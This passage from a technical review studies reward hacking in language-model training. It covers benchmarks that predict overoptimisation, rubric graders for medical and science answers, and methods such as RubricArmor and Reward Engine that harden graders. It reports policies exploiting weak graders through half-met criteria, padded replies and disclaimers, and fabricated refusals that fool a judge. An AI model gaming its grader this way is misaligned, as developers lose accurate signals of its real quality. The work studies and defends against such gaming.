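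They worked with mathematics, where answer keys could provide the gold score, and with 14 existing reward models. To see how each held up under optimisation, they let it pick the best of up to 1,024 solutions to a problem. As the number of solutions grew, they tracked the reward model's score and the true accuracy of its choices. Their measure of overoptimisation is

γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-accuracy curve

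A γ of zero means the reward model's score matches the truth throughout. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 solutions per reward model, so the team looked for a small test that could predict it. The table lists five test designs with their *r*², the share of the variation in γ that the test scores account for. The two columns are for different policies.

| Right solutions in the test | Wrong solutions in the test | Mistral-based policy | Llama 3 policy |
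|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One GPT-4o solution in three styles | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.89 | 0.71 |

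The top row is the design RewardBench used for mathematics, and it predicted almost nothing. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written ones, so a reward model could score well by detecting the difference in style. The best designs removed such clues, used solutions from many models, and compared several right answers with several wrong ones. Rewriting the same solution in different styles added little.

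Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test only because it predicts γ well. One design had an *r*² of nearly 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for the results of reinforcement learning, where another design exceeded 0.83. Their approach also beat the existing benchmarks on code and safety, where they used a reward model to select from 16 answers instead of training a policy. They did not try it on writing.

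Raychev's validation test lacks most of what made the better designs predictive. It compares only human-written stories, two at a time. A stronger test for fiction would collect several stories per prompt from many models, including the one being trained, and match them for length. Several readers would rate each story, and the judge would be scored on every comparison between a better story and a worse one. WritingPreferenceBench already draws on twenty models, but it compares only two texts at a time.

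Readers' ratings would make this test more expensive than one with an answer key. The test would also need to compare stories across prompts, because a judge that ranked every group correctly could still reward a policy for starting every story the same way.

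## Rubric graders in medicine and science

Answers to medical questions are harder to check than answers to mathematics problems, but easier to check than short stories. A medical question can have many good replies, so no answer key can mark a whole reply, but parts of any reply are plainly right or wrong. A rubric written for that one question lists such parts, and the judge, or *grader*, answers yes or no to each item, such as whether the reply names at least three symptoms or advises the user to see a doctor. These criteria are far more specific than Kimi K2's, which apply to almost any request.

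The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the grader credits:

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the grader credits that criterion and 0 otherwise. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a reply that earns credit for the first and last criteria scores 0.7.

Two doctors may disagree about which of two replies is better, but they will usually agree on whether a reply names three symptoms. A developer can therefore check each of a rubric grader's verdicts almost as if it were an answer to a math problem. Choosing the criteria and their weights still requires judgment, and no program can check whether that choice is right.

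### A weak grader and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published a study of policies trained on rubrics of this kind. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field they ran the training twice, changing only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been the gold evaluator in the chat experiment. The gold evaluator in this study was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics but did not affect the reward.

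Before training, the team compared the graders with the panel's majority vote on replies to 1,000 prompts in each field.

| Grader | Field | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

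The error columns are shares of all criteria, so the false-positive rates would be higher.

The team also compared the models with human experts on a separate set of answers. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Its macro-F1 was about 80, and theirs ranged from 79.4 to 81.3. When it disagrees with the panel, the panel may therefore be wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

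### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 held-out prompts every 25 training steps to see how much of its progress was real. They looked only at criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

Suppose the grader newly credits four criteria with weights of 7, 5, 5 and 3. The panel unanimously rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one of the two with weight 5, and splits two to one on the other criterion with weight 5. The exploitation rate is (5 + 3)/20, or 40%. The team treats its figures as lower bounds because split verdicts do not count.

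With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies did no better with the weak grader. In medicine, the rate for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rising rate can exaggerate the problem. The policy's replies vary from one checkpoint to the next, so the grader will always credit a few new criteria by mistake. Once real improvements run out, those mistakes make up most of the new credits, even if the policy has not become better at fooling the grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this by tracking the share of all criteria, old and new, that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects.

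The panel's scores are clearer evidence. In medicine, the policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.25 to 0.38 by about step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, the policy rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then slipped to 0.35. The weak grader's scores kept rising until the end of training, or close to it, while the panel's fell. This fits the definition of reward hacking, although both policies kept most of their gains. With the strong grader, the grader's and the panel's scores rose together and peaked near the end of training.

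Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Both medical policies started at 0.214. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The team reports a 25% loss, which does not match the scores it lists.) The policy trained with the strong grader peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

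A fabricated refusal like those that fooled GPT-OSS-120B in the chat experiment would probably score low here, because it would not include the names of three symptoms. But a rubric does not make up for a weak grader. The chat policies hacked a non-reasoning judge even when it had rubrics.

### Full credit for half the work

Mahmoud's team used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the grader had made.

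- In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them. For example, a grader might give full credit for naming a drug's side effect when the criterion also required advice on when to stop taking the drug.
- In 35%, the grader filled in something the reply had left out, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29%, the grader accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

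The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the share of each kind was nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training. This is encouraging for testing graders in advance, because these policies mostly led their graders to make more of the same kinds of mistakes as before.

A developer could test a grader by taking a reply that meets both parts of a criterion, deleting the text that meets one part, and checking whether the grader withdraws credit. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes deletion tests like this, in which the grader sometimes still gave credit after the text that had earned it was removed. Correcting one such error can change the sign of a reply's advantage in GRPO, so a single error can determine whether training encourages or discourages the reply.

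### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate takes a lot of compute, because three leading models have to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose another signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which takes less compute because it needs no grader.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten replies to each test prompt.
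2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each reply, once with the rubric in its instructions and once without.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all the replies.

If the log-probabilities are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. A gap close to zero means the policy writes much the same reply with or without the rubric.

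The method works because the policy can meet most criteria when they are in its instructions. Before any training, the panel gave the policy's medical replies 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. No policy in these runs came close to 0.75 without the rubric. Much of this training therefore seems to teach the policy to predict what the rubric will contain.

Within each run, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping where the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the grader's score peaked. However, the gap measures only how closely the policy's replies resemble ones written to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric encourages a bad habit, the gap can keep closing as the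 habit spreads.

### When a correct grader rewards a worse reply

A better grader makes fewer mistakes in applying the rubric, but it cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. To look for such faults, the team had the panel of three models compare replies from the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

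| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The replies had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics favored longer replies, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other unwanted content. The share of inclusion criteria that the replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any reply, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A rubric's author can list the facts a good reply should contain but can't list every way a reply might mislead or ramble.

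The strong grader still limited the drop in overall quality, which was more than twice as large with the weak grader in medicine and about five times as large in science.

The judges without rubrics, however, had a prompt that told them to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long reply with several errors below a short, accurate one. That prompt may explain some of the reversal, and no doctors compared the replies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar comparison with two other judges and a different policy. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. On writing and dialogue, both preferred the trained policy. The reversal is therefore fairly well supported in medicine, uncertain in science, and absent from the writing and dialogue tests.

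### Missing criteria or the wrong arithmetic

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also disputes the cause. Its medical policy's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria not used in training. A language model applied both sets of criteria. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

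The researchers blame the weighted sum. A reply that fails to tell the user to go to hospital can earn back the lost points with reminders about rest and fluids. They therefore grouped the existing criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the reply met every criterion in it. A reply that meets two of three equally weighted criteria in a group gets no credit for them, whereas a sum would give it two-thirds. This change raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of what had been lost in training. Halving the maximum length of replies raised it only to 27.1.

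So the arithmetic clearly matters, but most of the loss remained, and missing criteria could explain much of it. Grouping also has a drawback. The training grader gave one verdict per group, so each group became a criterion with several parts, and the Scale AI study found that graders most often give full credit for partial work on such criteria. Checking each part separately and having a program combine the verdicts might avoid this.

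### Writing the bad reply before the policy does

A developer can look for omissions in a rubric before training by trying to cheat it. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one language model write poor replies that would still earn full marks. A second model confirmed that the flaw was real and serious, and a third revised the rubric. The revision had to lower the bad reply's score and pass a review of whether the other valid criteria were intact. In one example, a reply correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the city's name, and the revised one also checked its location.

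The repaired rubrics picked the better of two replies 77.1% of the time on average, versus 70.1% for the originals. When the first model described possible flaws instead of writing a flawed reply, the figure was 71.7%.

Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on ordinary chat requests. The smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.3% with the repaired rubrics and 18.2% with the originals. For the strongest policy, the difference was less than one percentage point. The team did not track a gold score during training, so the results do not show whether the repairs delayed reward hacking.

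### Reward Engine: repairs that must not break old cases

Fixing one criterion can spoil another. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a rule similar to regression testing in software. The paper describes a Huawei system that builds a reward for agents that do office work.

1. Three language models list what a good result requires, and another turns each requirement into a check that the system can run again. For a weekly report, a check might recalculate the completion rate from the source data. A report that gives 92% when the data give 78% then fails.
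2. The system creates test cases, which include correct work, work with a deliberate error and near misses. Other language models label these cases without seeing the checks.
3. When a check disagrees with a label, the system proposes a repair. It accepts the repair only if every case that the checks already judged correctly stays correct, at least one failed case now comes out right, and no case is left undecided.
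4. The system freezes the checks while the agent revises its work against them. It can update them between rounds, but not during one, so an apparent gain cannot come from a change in the standard.

If the checks judge 18 of 20 cases correctly, the system will reject a repair that fixes both failures but breaks one old case, even though the total would rise to 19. Under this rule, the set of correctly judged cases can only grow during testing. But the labels come from language models, whose accuracy Feng and colleagues did not measure, and the system enforces wrong labels as strictly as right ones. The tests also miss any requirement that none of the models thought of.

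On Claw-Eval, a benchmark for agents, the share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 78.4% to 83.7%. On a set of 50 office tasks, the average score rose by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The checks did not reverse the benchmarks' ranking of two results in 82.3% of pairs on the office tasks and 80.5% on Claw-Eval. This measure is generous because ties do not count as reversals. Feng and colleagues report no version without the testing and repairs, so it is unknown how much those steps contributed. They also left the agent's weights unchanged, so it had no chance to learn the frozen checks' weaknesses over hundreds of training steps.

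### Rubrics that change with the agent

A rubric can go out of date if it is never updated. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents whose model stays fixed while the *harness* changes, which is everything around the model, including its instructions, tools and memory. In each round, the system turns recurring failures into new criteria, and a judge scores each run against them without knowing whether the task succeeded.

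A new criterion has to pass an entry test. The system rejects it if it applies to fewer than a fifth of the runs, if no failed run violates it, or if more than 90% of runs violate it, including more than 90% of the successful ones. After that, its place depends mainly on how well a violation predicts failure:

*P* = Pr(failure | violated) − Pr(failure | applicable)

Suppose a criterion applies to 40 runs, of which 20 failed, and 12 of the 16 runs that violated it failed. Then *P*, the failure rate among violating runs minus the overall failure rate, is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The system retires criteria whose *P* stays below 0.10 for three rounds. It sets a criterion aside when the problem it targets disappears and brings it back if the problem returns.

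On unseen tasks in five fields, the original agent averaged 44.2%. Improving the harness raised the average to 45.8% without a rubric, 53.7% with the evolving rubric, and 44.4% with a rubric frozen after the start. Chen and colleagues conclude that an outdated rubric can be worse than none, but a difference of 1.4 points on test sets of 36 to 100 tasks is weak evidence for this. The evolving rubric's nine-point lead over the frozen one is stronger evidence that updating the rubric helps.

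The rubric in this system only suggests improvements. The system adopts a new harness if it scores more than five points higher on separate validation tasks, so an agent gains nothing by fooling the judge. Changing a rubric is riskier when it sets the reward, because the policy immediately starts learning from any bad change. *CARE* (2026) still argues for updating such rubrics during training, because a fixed set cannot cover behaviors that appear only later.

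### What each gate could catch

| Check | Grader misapplies a criterion | Rubric omits a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics or code | Only if the same weakness shows up there | No |
| Accuracy on single criteria, including half-met ones | Yes, for the kinds of mistake in the test | No |
| RubricArmor | Sometimes, when a mistaken verdict gives a bad reply full marks | Yes, if one model produces the fault and another recognises it |
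| Reward Engine | Yes, if the labels are right | Yes, if one of the models thinks of the requirement |
| Evolving rubric | Indirectly, by retiring criteria that do not predict failure | Yes, if the fault makes tasks fail |

A mathematics test might exclude a grader that reasons badly, but a grader that can spot a wrong sum may still fail to notice that a response meets only half of a medical criterion. Testing graders on real criteria is more direct. The grader that agreed with the panel 92% of the time was much harder to exploit than the one that agreed 76% to 83% of the time, though this compares only two graders. Neither test can reveal what a rubric omits, because a grader that applies an incomplete rubric perfectly will pass both.

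The gates that can find omissions all need to recognise a bad result. RubricArmor and Reward Engine use language models to do this, while the evolving rubric uses whether the task succeeded. In creative writing, these methods work best on obvious faults. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a writing run in which an agent inspected the policy's output and found word-count tags, placeholders and leftover template text in high-reward stories. The agent added a penalty at step 15. A dull but tidy story has no such marks, and a model that scores dull stories highly would not report that the rubric fails to penalise them.
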